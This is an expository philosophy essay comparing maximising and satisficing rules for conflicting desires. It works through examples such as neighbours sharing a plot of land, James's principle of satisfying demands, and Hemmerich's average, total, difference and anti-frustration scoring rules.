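# Satisficing and maximising when preferences cannot all be satisfied

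## What it means that preferences cannot all be satisfied

Maximising and satisficing are two rules for choosing among options. A maximiser scores every available option and takes one with the highest score. A satisficer sets an aspiration level in advance and takes any option that reaches it, even if a better one is available. A woman selling her car maximises if she collects all the bids and takes the highest. She satisfices if she decides that 5,000 euros will do and accepts the first bid of at least that much.

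Satisficing and maximising both need something to score, and what people want is an obvious candidate. But individuals and groups often want things that they cannot all have. One can then score each outcome by the share of desires it satisfies, or write a reward function, which attaches a number to each state or step, and try to maximise its expected sum over time, or ask only whether an outcome is good enough. These approaches can disagree about who should lose, and some of them make it tempting to change what people want instead of giving it to them. Wants also conflict in several different ways, and no rule for ranking outcomes deals with all of them.

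### Desires, preferences and states

A desire is an attitude towards a state of affairs, held with some strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant and keep returning to it. Philosophers dispute which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. For ranking outcomes, exactly what Nora desires matters more than which effect is essential. She might want to drink a cup soon, to drink one some day, or merely to have one in front of her, and different events would satisfy each desire. It therefore helps to write the desire out with a "that", as in "Nora desires that she drink a cup of tea in the near future".

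When someone wants to drink something, her desire is satisfied if she drinks it and frustrated if she does not. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls this the standard view, and Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) state it in terms of possible worlds: a desire for p is satisfied in exactly the worlds where p is true. The person need not feel anything. As Skow (2009) points out in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, she may not know that she has got what she wanted. Her desire is satisfied even if she believes that she has not. Shaw also recognises a more bodily sense, in which a desire to eat is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, through eating. An insatiable eater's desire is satisfied in the standard sense while he is eating, but never in the bodily sense. Anyone who scores outcomes by satisfied desires needs the standard sense, because it lets them tell from a description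 of an outcome which desires it satisfies.

Strictly speaking, a preference compares options. "Ana prefers X to Y" ranks X above Y, whereas "Ana desires X" evaluates X alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* begins with this distinction. A person can prefer a broken arm to a broken leg and desire neither. In loose speech, "preferences" also covers desires, and people who complain that preferences cannot all be satisfied usually mean desires. In the strict sense, someone who strictly prefers A to B does not also strictly prefer B to A, and the options compared are usually mutually exclusive, so taking one means giving up the rest.

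The natural options to compare are complete outcomes, or states. A state specifies how everything relevant turns out, in enough detail to settle whether each desire is satisfied. A state is feasible if the chooser can bring it about, and a set of desires is jointly unsatisfiable when no feasible state satisfies them all. A maximiser chooses a feasible state that no other feasible state outscores. A satisficer chooses any feasible state that reaches the aspiration level, though there may be no such state.

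Strength is harder to define. On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on it when she believes she could satisfy either but not both. Strength is therefore defined in terms of conflict between desires. A known weakness of this account is that a parent who is sleepy or in a low mood may be slower to act for her child's welfare without wanting it any less. The account also covers only desires held by the same person, so it gives no way to compare the strength of Ana's desire with that of Ben's.

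### Logical and practical conflict

Someone who wants p and also wants not-p has logically conflicting desires. For example, a man might want to be at his brother's wedding and also want to stay away from it. More money or time would not help him satisfy both desires, because exactly one of them is satisfied in every state, feasible or not.

People often miss such conflicts because they describe the same thing in two ways. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, takes a case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey in which a gourmand thinks it good for her to eat dishes from Julia Child's recipes and bad for her to eat French cooking. Child's recipes are French, so no change in her circumstances would let her eat those dishes and avoid French cooking. Someone who points this out gives her a reason to revise one of the two judgements.

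Davies compares her with a customer who wants two cakes but has the money for only one. This is a practical conflict. Cheaper cakes would end it, and the customer has made no mistake to correct. After buying one cake, the customer still wants the other.

A desire that loses a practical conflict should still be counted in scoring, as an unsatisfied desire. A strong reading of the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's theory of well-being would leave it out, because on that theory the values that count must be capable of being fulfilled together over time. Davies seems right that this reading is too strong. Suppose someone values becoming a chef and values becoming an accountant, but cannot be both. If the unfulfilled value dropped out, she would lose nothing by becoming a chef, yet such choices are hard precisely because they involve a loss.

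Checking desires two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a tenant wants the window open (p), wants the heater on (q), and wants not to have both at once, because of the bill. The window and heater have four possible combined states.

| State | "Window open" | "Heater on" | "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, on | satisfied | satisfied | unsatisfied |
| Open, off | satisfied | unsatisfied | satisfied |
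| Shut, on | unsatisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Shut, off | unsatisfied | unsatisfied | satisfied |

For any two of the three desires, some row satisfies both, but no row satisfies all three. The same is true of larger sets. If we take any number of independent desires and add a desire that they not all come true, the whole set cannot be satisfied, but leaving out any one desire makes the rest satisfiable together. Similarly, someone with 8 euros can buy any two of three cakes that cost 4 euros each, but not all three. So a chooser who has checked every pair of desires, or even every triple, still has to go through the states to find out whether the whole set can be satisfied.

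### Preferences that run in a circle

Preferences in the strict sense can also be incoherent as a set even when each pairwise preference is coherent on its own. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz calls a preference ordering cyclical if an agent strictly prefers each item in some sequence to the one before it, and strictly prefers the first item to the last. The simplest case is preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

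People can form such a cycle through ordinary comparisons. In an example from the literature on preference, a buyer compares three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 only for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 only for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for its blue ball. This requires some of the colour differences to be too small for her to care about, which seems plausible. Whichever box she takes, she prefers another. Holler (2015), in *Welfare, preferences and the reconstruction of desires*, concludes that satisfying a circular desire never brings happiness, because a more highly valued one always remains unsatisfied.

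Cyclic preferences are a worse problem for a maximiser than scarcity. The customer in the bakery can at least have the cake she wants more. When preferences form a cycle, there is no best option, and no scoring method can produce one, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Majority votes can give a group cyclic preferences even when no member's own preferences are cyclic.

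The best-known argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector with this cycle owns stamp A. A dealer offers her C for A plus 10 cents, then B for C plus 10 cents, then A for B plus 10 cents. She accepts each time, and ends with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she can trade stamps against money and that she will pay something more for each stamp she prefers, however much she has already paid. Both assumptions can be disputed. A simpler argument is that preferences ought to guide choice, and a cycle over three options can't guide a choice among all three. Critics reply that many preferences guide no choice, such as a ticket holder's preferences over the results of a lottery. That reply has some force against the claim that every cycle is irrational, but it is little help to someone who has to pick one of the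 three boxes.

### Desires about whether desires are satisfied

Suppose Mara's only desire is that Rose's desire be satisfied, and Rose's only desire is that Mara's be frustrated. Mara's desire cannot consistently be either satisfied or frustrated. If it is satisfied, then Rose's is too, which means that Mara's is frustrated. If it is frustrated, then Rose's is satisfied, which means that Mara's is satisfied too.

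The version for one person is known as the paradox of desire. It began as an objection to the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and Skow traces it to a 2004 book by the philosopher Fred Feldman. On the simplest form of that theory, a person's welfare at a moment is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. Skow imagines a man whose ordinary desires, for cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, are mostly frustrated and contribute −6 to his welfare. He also has a desire of strength 10 to be badly off, which means having welfare below zero. If that desire is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4, so he is not badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

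Aggregation, which combines many desires into one ranking, starts from a record of which desires each state satisfies. Nobody can write that record for Mara and Rose, whether the plan is to add, average or weight, so their problem is not one of aggregation. Davies gives an example. Exactly nine of Pythagoras's judgements about what is good for him have been satisfied, and his remaining judgement is that it would be good for him if fewer than ten were. If this tenth judgement is satisfied, the total rises to ten, so it is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, the total stays at nine, so it is. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, has no use for the count but still could not say whether the tenth judgement is satisfied.

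The desire to be badly off is a less clear example. Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, argues that there is nothing defective about wanting one's life to go badly, and that a contradiction appears only when one adds a theory that ties how well a life goes to whether such attitudes match the facts. The contradiction also depends on how strong the desire is. If the man's desire has a strength of 5 instead of 10, it can be satisfied at a welfare of −1 without contradiction. Chris Heathwood, whom Bradley quotes, answers that the same loop arises without any theory of welfare if the man desires that his balance of satisfaction over frustration be negative. In Heathwood's case the sum is part of what the man wants, and nobody uses it to rank anything. The problem therefore seems to come from desires whose satisfaction depends on itself, even if the desire to be badly off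 becomes one of these only when a theory of welfare is added.

One response is to deny that anyone can have such desires. This is plausible for the bare desire that this very desire not be satisfied, which gives no consistent way to sort possible worlds into wanted and unwanted. But it has odd results for the desire to be badly off. Skow describes a man eating peanuts, who desires them with strength 20 and desires to be badly off with strength 10. There is no contradiction, since his welfare is 10. Once his appetite for peanuts fades below 10 as he eats, however, the response implies that he must stop desiring to be badly off, though he would notice no change except in his appetite.

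Skow prefers to give up the assumption that satisfaction is all or nothing. Let a desire be satisfied to any degree from −1 (wholly frustrated) to 1 (wholly satisfied), and let it contribute its strength times that degree. Suppose that welfare W can range from −M to M, and that the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M. Then

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M), which gives W = −6M/(M + 10).

If M is 20, the man's welfare is −4 and his desire is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the −6. Any continuous relation between welfare and degree of satisfaction would do in place of the straight line, because the net satisfaction on the right of the equation falls as W rises, so the two sides must be equal at some value of W. If Mara's desire is satisfied exactly as far as Rose's is, and Rose's exactly as far as Mara's is frustrated, both are satisfied to degree zero. Skow accepts the drawback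 that nobody can have a desire to be badly off with a sharp cut-off at zero. The repair changes what it is for a desire to be satisfied, but welfare is still added up in the same way.

### Ten desires about one plot of land

Desires about sheds and swings raise none of these puzzles, but they are enough to make rules of choice conflict. Ana, Ben and Cleo live beside an empty plot that the town has offered them for shared use. Ana wants six things on it: vegetable beds, fruit trees, a compost heap, a greenhouse, beehives and a pond. Ben wants a parking space for his van and a workshop. Cleo wants a swing for her children and a lawn big enough for football. All ten desires are stipulated to be equally strong, because the usual account of strength offers little basis for comparing one person's desires with another's.

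The town has approved three plans and will approve no others. Plan X is a garden with everything Ana wants. Plan Y has the parking space, the workshop, the swing and the lawn. Plan Z has the vegetable beds, the fruit trees, the compost heap, the parking space and the swing.

| Plan | Ana's desires satisfied (of 6) | Ben's (of 2) | Cleo's (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
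| Z | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The conflict is practical, since a larger plot would hold all ten things. For each person, some plan satisfies all of his or her desires, and for Ben and Cleo it is the same plan. Moving from Z to X would give Ana her greenhouse, beehives and pond, but Ben would lose his parking space and Cleo her swing. Moving from Z to Y would give Ben his workshop and Cleo her lawn, but leave Ana with nothing she wants.

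## Scoring a state by the average satisfaction of desires

One way to choose among the three plans is to count the desires each one satisfies and take the plan with the highest count. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher William James defended a similar rule for ethics in general. He argued that not every demand can be met, so the best act is the one that meets as many as possible.

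### James's principle

James begins with a world that contains only physical things. He says that no state of that world could be better than another, because there is nobody for whom it would be better. If one creature with feelings is added, whatever it feels to be good is good for it. If more creatures are added, they make claims on one another. James concludes that no obligation exists without a claim that somebody actually makes, and that some obligation exists wherever somebody makes one. He supports the second half by challenging the reader to prove that the slightest demand of the weakest creature ought not to be satisfied. The only proof he can imagine is to produce another creature whose demand runs the other way.

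The two halves need separate arguments. *Strenuous Moral Living*, a commentary on the essay, reads James as working out the conditions under which moral terms make sense. That supports the claim that obligations depend on demands, but it doesn't show that every demand creates an obligation. James relies on his challenge to establish that, and someone who thinks a torturer's wishes count for nothing will not accept the burden of proof. A reader who grants both halves still needs a further premise, that obligations to different people add up, to conclude that more satisfied demands are better than fewer.

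James also argues by elimination. Philosophers have taken the essence of the good to be happiness, harming no one, obeying God, or the survival of the species. He finds some of these too narrow and others too vague to settle anything. Happiness is the best candidate, but many human impulses never aim at it. He concludes that all goods share only the fact that somebody demands them. A philosopher who wants to be impartial must therefore count his own ideals among everyone else's, and he can't choose between them by taste. If he could create universes, he would create one in which every demand was satisfied as soon as it was made. In the actual world, a man cannot drink and smoke and also keep his nerves in good condition, so some demands must go unmet.

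James states the principle in several ways that are not equivalent. He recommends satisfying as many demands as possible, but also leaving the smallest sum of dissatisfaction, and elsewhere he says that a desire is binding to the extent of its amount. Two weak desires always outweigh one strong one if we count desires, but they may not if we measure amount. He also hopes that the more inclusive side will win, meaning the side that does some justice to the losers' interests. Plan X satisfies six desires, Z five and Y four, so a count favours X. But X gives Ben and Cleo nothing, while Z gives each neighbour half of what he or she wants, so Z looks much more like the inclusive settlement. James's practical advice is to invent a way of realising one's own ideals that also satisfies other people's, so he would probably have told the neighbours to ask for a fourth plan, but the town has ruled that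 out.

James did not expect anyone to apply the principle by calculation. He says that no abstract principle yields an accurate and useful scale of goods. When demands conflict, he presumes in favour of custom, because laws and customs are the product of a long experiment in what satisfies people. Slavery and judicial torture, for example, ended in response to complaints against them. But he treats no settlement as final, and anyone may break a rule in the hope of a better arrangement if they are ready to stake their life and character on it. The test is how much outcry follows. A fully valid ranking of demands would exist only in the mind of a divine thinker, and he says we do not know what such a thinker thinks.

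One of James's own examples is a problem for counting demands. He imagines that millions could be kept permanently happy if one lost soul, far away, led a life of lonely torture, and says that we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept happiness on those terms. He uses the case to show that some moral feelings do not come from associations with pleasure, and he doesn't raise it against his own principle. A defender could say that our revulsion is itself a demand and should be counted, but the count would still favour the bargain if too few people were revolted.

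### Four formulas and one ranking

A formula for the principle has to specify how to treat unsatisfied desires. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) sets out four rules for combining one person's desires into a level of well-being, and the same formulas work for the pooled desires of several people. Each desire has a positive strength w, and each state satisfies it to a degree s between 0 and 1. In the plot example, w is always 1 and s is always 0 or 1.

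Let W, the total weight of the pool, be the sum of all the strengths, and let T, the satisfied weight, be the sum of w × s over all the desires. The unsatisfied weight is the sum of w × (1 − s), which equals W − T.

| Rule | What it scores | Formula | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | satisfied weight as a share of the whole | T/W | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | satisfied weight | T | 6 | 5 | 4 |
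| Difference | satisfied minus unsatisfied weight | 2T − W | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Anti-frustration | minus the unsatisfied weight | T − W | −4 | −5 | −6 |

All four rules put X first, Z second and Y last, and they will always agree on the ranking if the same desires with the same strengths are in the pool whichever state comes about. W is then a constant, so each formula multiplies T by a positive constant (1/W, 1, 2 and 1 respectively) and adds another constant (0, 0, −W and −W). A state with a higher T therefore has a higher score under every rule, and states that tie under one rule tie under all four. For the same reason, James's instructions to leave the smallest sum of dissatisfaction and to satisfy the greatest sum of desire are equivalent, provided that he measures both by strength.

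The four rules also agree about gambles when the chooser ranks them by expected score. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected average of (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, the same as Z's score. The toss and Z also tie under the other three rules, at 5, 0 and −5. Somebody who cares only about these scores therefore has no reason to prefer Z, which gives every neighbour half, to a toss that will leave either Ana or both Ben and Cleo with nothing.

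Conflict among desires therefore gives no reason to choose one of these rules over another. They can rank states differently when people gain or lose desires from one state to the next, because the pool then changes and W is no longer fixed. Averaging each person's share separately is a different rule that can rank the plans differently even with a fixed pool.

The four rules do differ in where they place zero. On the difference rule, Z is exactly neutral. On the anti-frustration rule, every state with an unsatisfied desire scores below zero, so if zero marks the point where a life is worth living, a single weak unsatisfied desire makes a life not worth living. Hemmerich reports that Christoph Fehige, who defends the rule, accepts this conclusion. Peter Singer, who once tentatively favoured the rule, proposed adding a constant so that a certain amount of frustration counts as zero, though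 he conceded that this looks ad hoc. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, but the position of zero matters to a satisficer who demands a score above zero. Such a person accepts all three plans on the total rule, only X on the difference rule, and none on the anti-frustration rule.

### Aversions

The proof assumes that every strength is positive. The assumption holds if a dislike of stairs is just a desire not to climb them. But some philosophers treat an aversion as a separate attitude, and Hemmerich gives it a negative strength. An aversion is realised if the thing one is averse to happens.

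Suppose a tourist has a desire of strength 2 to see the view from a tower and an aversion of strength −3 to climbing the stairs. Under the total rule, climbing scores 2 − 3 = −1 and staying below scores 0. If we rewrite the aversion as a desire of strength 3 not to climb, climbing scores 2 and staying scores 3, so staying still ranks higher. In general, if A is the weight of the realised aversions, the total becomes T − A. The other three formulas, in their simplest versions, multiply this by a positive constant and add another constant, so the ranking stays the same.

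The scores are odd, though. With separate aversions, the average divides by the total absolute weight of desires and aversions, so it runs from −1 to 1. A man with one satisfied desire and one unrealised aversion, both of absolute strength 1, scores only 1/2, although nothing could go better for him. If his aspiration level were 0.9, he would reject the best state he could possibly have. On the difference rule, an unrealised aversion adds to the score, and Hemmerich asks whether a strong aversion to eating blue apples really makes anyone better off.

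One repair he mentions is to count unsatisfied desires against a state but let unrealised aversions count for nothing. This does break the agreement. If the tourist climbs, she gets 2 for the view and loses 3 for the stairs, for a total of −1. If she stays, she loses 2 for the missed view and gets nothing for avoiding the stairs, for a total of −2, so climbing now scores higher. The repaired rule doubles the difference that satisfying a desire makes, since doing so both adds the desire's strength and avoids subtracting it, but it leaves the difference that avoiding an aversion makes unchanged. Anyone who adopts the rule needs a way to tell an aversion to stairs from a desire to avoid them, because whether the rule favours climbing may depend on which the tourist has.

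### Finding the best state

If the desires of the tenant with the window and the heater are equally strong, three of the four states tie. Suppose instead that the strengths are 3 for having the window open, 2 for having the heater on and 1 for not having both at once, so W is 6.

| State | Satisfied weight | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Open, on | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5/6 |
| Open, off | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4/6 |
| Shut, on | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3/6 |
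| Shut, off | 1 | 1/6 |

The best reachable score is 5/6, and the tenant reaches it by opening the window, turning on the heater and paying the bill.

Computer scientists call this task the weighted maximum satisfiability problem. The input is a set of yes-or-no variables and a list of weighted conditions, each satisfied when at least one of its statements is true. For instance, the condition that the window must not be open while the heater is on becomes "the window is shut or the heater is off". The task is to set the variables so that the satisfied conditions have the greatest possible total weight. Limits on what is feasible can be included as conditions with weights so large that satisfying other conditions never makes up for breaking one.

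With two variables one can write out all the states, but each further variable doubles their number, and thirty yes-or-no choices make more than a billion. A clever method might skip most of these states, but probably no method can do so quickly in every case. For example, a host wants to invite as many friends as possible. For each friend, she has a desire of strength 1 that he or she come. For each pair who have quarrelled, she has a desire of strength 2 that they not both come. Dropping one member of a quarrelling pair from the guest list frustrates a desire of strength 1 and satisfies at least one of strength 2, so the best list is the largest group of friends with no quarrels among them. Finding the largest such group in an arbitrary network of quarrels is a standard example of an NP-hard problem. A method that solved every such problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of its size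 would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

By contrast, the host can easily find out whether she can have everything she wants. She imagines inviting everyone and checks whether any two have quarrelled. The hard part begins only if two of them have. There is no general guarantee that a computer program will find the best answer, but in practice programs often do, even for problems with thousands of variables, because the problems people face tend to have a structure the programs can exploit.

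A satisficer with an aspiration level of one half can stop after looking at two states, if every combination is feasible and every desire has the form "at least one of these". The two can be any state and its exact opposite, in which every yes becomes a no and every no a yes. A desire that fails in the first state is satisfied in the second, because everything it lists switches from false to true. Together the two states therefore satisfy at least the whole weight W, so the better one satisfies at least half of it. The tenant's states "open, on" and "shut, off", for example, satisfy weights of 5 and 1. A higher aspiration level may bring the difficulty back, because finding out whether there is a list of at least twelve friends without quarrels is in general as hard as finding the longest such list.

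None of this troubles the three neighbours, who have only three plans to score. Their difficulty is with the list of desires.

### What belongs on the list

Suppose the town clerk writes down Ben's wish for a parking space three times, as "a parking space", "somewhere to leave the van" and "a place for the van off the street". The list now has twelve entries, each of strength 1. X and Y each satisfy six and Z satisfies seven, so Z overtakes X although nobody wants anything new. With only two entries for the parking space, X and Z would have tied at 6/11. A neighbour who understood the rule would therefore have a reason to describe each wish in as many ways as the clerk allowed.

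Exact repetition is easy to stop. Hemmerich assigns one number to each feature of an outcome, so if someone has several desires for the same feature, the number stands for their net strength. The clerk then has to decide when two descriptions pick out the same feature. To do this, the clerk should ask whether any possible state, even one that the town would never approve, would satisfy one description but not the other. This test separates Ben's parking space from Cleo's swing and still catches the three names for the parking space. Checking only feasible states would merge too many desires. Plans X and Z both contain the vegetable beds, the fruit trees and the compost heap, and Y contains none of these, so Ana's three desires would count as one. Her greenhouse, beehives and pond would also become one, Ben's parking space would merge with Cleo's swing, and his workshop with her lawn. Four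 entries would remain, and if each counted equally, every plan would satisfy two of them.

Scoring by average satisfaction does not settle whether someone who wants two things also wants them together. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences – an Introduction*, include among the candidate axioms for a logic of desire the principle that someone who wants p and wants q wants "p and q". The desire for both is satisfied in different possible states from the desire for p or the desire for q, so it would get its own entry in the average. Ana's six desires would yield 63 entries, one for every selection from the six, while Ben and Cleo would have three each. Counted equally, these 69 entries give X a score of 0.91, Z 0.13 and Y 0.09. Including the combinations does not change the order here, but it can in other cases. Suppose two people have five independent desires each. Without the combinations,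 a state that satisfies three of each person's desires beats one that satisfies all five of one person's and none of the other's, by six to five. With the combinations, it loses by 14 to 31.

The principle also implies that the tenant has a single desire for something logically impossible. That seems a poor description of a person who can't have everything they want. Even if the principle is right about what people want, the score should not count combinations of desires in addition to the desires that make them up.

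A common response is to count only intrinsic desires, those for something for its own sake. According to Fehige and Wessels, moral theories based on preferences typically do this. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the usual reason with an example. A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she will be skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, and it snows anyway. Her desire is satisfied, but intuitively the snow does her no good.

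The restriction removes some double counting, because the clerk no longer counts both a wish for an end and a wish for the means to it. It can also change the result. If Ana wants the compost heap and the greenhouse only for the sake of her vegetables, and the clerk strikes out both, eight desires remain and each plan satisfies four of them. But it is not obvious that the clerk should strike them out. Heathwood describes a father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card and does see them. This seems good for the father, though he may want the marks only as a means to something else. The restriction also leaves double counting in place when a person wants several overlapping things for their own sake, such as a beautiful garden, a beautiful place to live and beautiful surroundings.

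Other proposals would exclude irrational or ill-informed desires, or desires about whether other people get what they want. Heathwood argues that a count of actual desires can often manage without such filters. In his example, a man wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy that desire but frustrate his later desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so he may do better overall by not eating it, even when all his desires are counted. This answer works only if the later desires carry enough weight, and some desires that people find worthless frustrate no others. Heathwood mentions John Rawls's example of an intelligent man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. James could hardly object to including this man's desire, because on his view the philosopher may not refuse any ideal a hearing. Excluding it would require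 a standard of worth that does not come from desires, and much of the appeal of counting desires was that it avoided such standards.

### Whether strength is a cure

Most philosophers who measure well-being by desires agree that satisfying a stronger desire does more good. If Ana's wish for a garden had strength 6 and the clerk divided it into six wishes of strength 1, plan X's weighted score would stay the same. So weighting desires by strength could make the score independent of how finely people describe their wants, provided that the strengths of the parts always add up to the strength of the whole.

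The strength of a desire is usually defined by which of two desires a person would act on, but this doesn't ensure that strengths can be added. Ben would fight exactly as hard for "somewhere to leave the van" as for "a parking space", so each description gets the full strength of the original desire. We would have to ask what he would give up for both together to find that it is no more than he would give up for one. The same question can show other cases where adding strengths gives the wrong total. For example, Cleo may want a swing much less if her children have a lawn to play on.

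Pursued far enough, such questions lead to theories that do not count desires at all. Heathwood distinguishes two ways of measuring a whole life. One adds up all the satisfactions and frustrations in it, and the other goes by which whole life the person most wants to lead. The two can give different results, because someone may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction of desire. Cleo could likewise compare the plans as wholes, with all the interactions taken into account, and duplicates would then do no harm. But the clerk would have three rankings of three plans, and no satisfied weight to pool.

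Decision theorists derive numbers from such rankings by offering a person gambles and inferring from the risks she accepts how much better one outcome is for her than another. If the tenant is indifferent between having only the heater for certain and a two-thirds chance of having only the open window, with a one-third chance of neither, then the heater is worth two thirds as much to her as the window, which fits strengths of 2 and 3. This method assumes that her choices under risk are consistent in certain ways, and Fehige and Wessels note that practically every axiom it uses is open to dispute. They add that even with those axioms, nobody has shown how to put different people's numbers on a common scale.

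The plot of land shows how much depends on that scale. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number changes nothing. But if only Ben's desires have strength 2 instead of 1, W is 12 and each of the three plans has a satisfied weight of 6. X wins if Ben's desires are any weaker than that, and Y wins if they are any stronger. Plan Z never wins outright, however strong each neighbour's desires are, because it satisfies exactly half of everybody's and so always scores midway between the other two. The stipulation that all ten desires are equally strong therefore decides the outcome, and gambles that Ben accepts or rejects on his own behalf can't show whether it is true.

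### Degrees of satisfaction

The formulas allow for partly satisfied desires but do not define what makes a desire half satisfied. Hemmerich permits any degree from 0 to 1 and notes that one could also require satisfaction to be all or nothing. The proof that the four rules agree covers both cases. One can again choose the zero point. If satisfaction is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as Skow did to deal with the paradox of desire, multiplying each desire's strength by its degree of satisfaction and adding the results gives the difference rule.

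Suppose the town offers Ben his parking space on weekdays only. We could measure his satisfaction by the share of the desired thing he gets, which is five days in seven, or 0.71. This works well enough for parking but badly for many other things. A person who wants to cross a river is not three-quarters satisfied by three quarters of a bridge, and a mountaineer who turns back just below the summit may not think he got most of what he wanted.

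The degree of satisfaction could instead depend on how strongly Ben wants the partial result. If he wants a weekday space with strength 0.9 and a full one with strength 1, the degree is 0.9. This deals with the bridge, since nobody wants three quarters of a bridge and the degree is therefore zero. But the degree now adds very little to the method. If w is the strength of the desire for the whole and v the strength of the desire for the part, the contribution to the score is w × (v/w), which is v. The clerk might as well have written down two all-or-nothing desires, one for weekday parking with strength 0.9 and one for also having the weekends with strength 0.1. The method also no longer measures how far the world matches what Ben wanted. On the standard view, a desire to have the space every day is not satisfied at all by having it five days a week.

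### Infinitely many desires

Replacing one desire that comes in degrees with several that do not can produce infinitely many desires. If Cleo wants the lawn to be as large as possible, up to 100 square metres, then for every size up to that limit she has a desire that the lawn be at least that large. If each desire has strength 1, a lawn of 60 square metres satisfies infinitely many desires and frustrates infinitely many, so T/W is infinity divided by infinity. A sensible answer is to give her desires a strength per square metre instead of individual strengths, spreading a fixed total evenly over the range so that 60 square metres earns 0.6 of it.

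This remedy needs a finite range of desires. Suppose that someone wants each of an infinite series of things with strength 1, and that a state satisfies only the odd-numbered desires. If the desires are counted in numerical order, the share that is satisfied approaches 1/2. But if two odd-numbered desires are listed before each even-numbered one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on), the share approaches 2/3. Neither order seems more correct, unless the desires have an order of their own, as desires about successive days do. Whatever the order, satisfying a thousand more of the desires would not change the limit, even though the person would get a thousand more things that she wanted.

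Strengths that shrink fast enough avoid both results. With strengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, W is 1, the order of the list does not matter, and every further satisfied desire raises the score. But almost all the desires must then count for almost nothing, whether or not the person cares less about them.

Desires that no decision affects can also dominate a pool. Hemmerich's examples include an adult's desire to live past the age of five. Such desires are satisfied in every feasible state, so they add the same amount to T as to W. This pushes all the averages towards 1 without changing the order of the states. If the three neighbours had ninety such desires among them, each of strength 1, the plans would score 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 instead of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A maximiser would still choose X, but a satisficer who had set an aspiration level of 0.9 would accept any of the three.

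Even well-behaved strengths do not guarantee a best state when there are infinitely many states to choose from. Fehige and Wessels mention this problem in the logic of obligation, where the usual rule is that people ought to bring about the best feasible world, but feasible worlds may keep getting better without end. If a woman with the shrinking strengths may name any whole number n and have her first n desires satisfied, her score will be 1 − 1/2ⁿ. A larger number always gives a higher score, so a maximiser has no best number to choose. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.99 can name 7 and score about 0.992.

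## Removing a conflict by changing the desires

The four rules give the same result for plans X, Y and Z only because the same ten desires exist whichever plan the town picks. But people also gain and lose desires. Ben might sell his van and lose interest in woodwork, or Cleo might take a liking to fruit trees.

Plan X satisfies six of the ten desires. The table shows how its score changes in three cases, each involving desires with a combined weight of 2.

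| Change | Total | Average | Difference | Anti-frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | −4 |
| Ben stops wanting the parking space and the workshop | 6 | 0.75 | 4 | −2 |
| Cleo comes to want two things the garden already has | 8 | 0.67 | 4 | −4 |
| The town finds room for Ben's parking space and workshop after all | 8 | 0.8 | 6 | −2 |

The total rule gives credit for satisfied desires, old or new, and none for losing an unsatisfied one. The anti-frustration rule gives credit for any fall in unsatisfied desire, so it gives the same credit whether Ben gets his parking space or stops wanting it. The difference rule gives equal credit for losing an unsatisfied desire and for gaining a satisfied one, and twice as much for satisfying an existing desire. All three changes also raise the average, but by amounts that depend on how well people are doing already. Satisfying Ben's desires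 raises the average more than deleting them does, unless they are the last unsatisfied desires in the pool, in which case both changes bring it to 1.

Suppose somebody talked Ana out of all six of her wishes. Plan Y would then satisfy every remaining wish and score 4 on the total, 1 on the average, 4 on the difference rule and 0 on the anti-frustration rule. By every rule except the total, this would be better than building plan X and leaving everyone's wishes alone. The average and anti-frustration scores would be the same if somebody instead talked Ben and Cleo out of their four wishes and the town built X.

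### Losing a desire that is not satisfied

Epicurus advised people to give up their taste for luxurious food and want simpler things. Many philosophers agree that losing an unsatisfied desire can itself make a person better off, apart from freeing time and money for other things. Their argument against the total rule starts from two people who get exactly the same things they want, though one of them also wants something she can't have. If she is worse off, the total rule is wrong, because it gives them the same score. The rule also gives 40 to a collector with forty satisfied desires and twenty unsatisfied ones, but only 10 to a hermit with ten desires, all satisfied. That the collector is doing four times as well seems implausible.

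A defender of the total rule can reply that unsatisfied desires usually come with disappointment and distraction, which people want to be rid of. Someone who loses such a desire satisfies her desire to be rid of them, so her total goes up. To test the rule, we therefore need an unsatisfied desire that bothers nobody. Suppose a woman wants a man she once met on a train to have recovered from his illness, and never learns that he died. It is much less clear that she would be better off if she stopped wanting this. The defender's reply seems a good answer to the first case, but it does not address the size of the gap between the collector and the hermit.

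The average fits Epicurus's view only in some cases. If aversions count separately, a person whose only aversion is fully realised scores −1. Hemmerich points out that she can raise her score by forming a desire that will never be satisfied. If that desire is as strong as the aversion, she scores −1/2.

### A depressed person with one desire left

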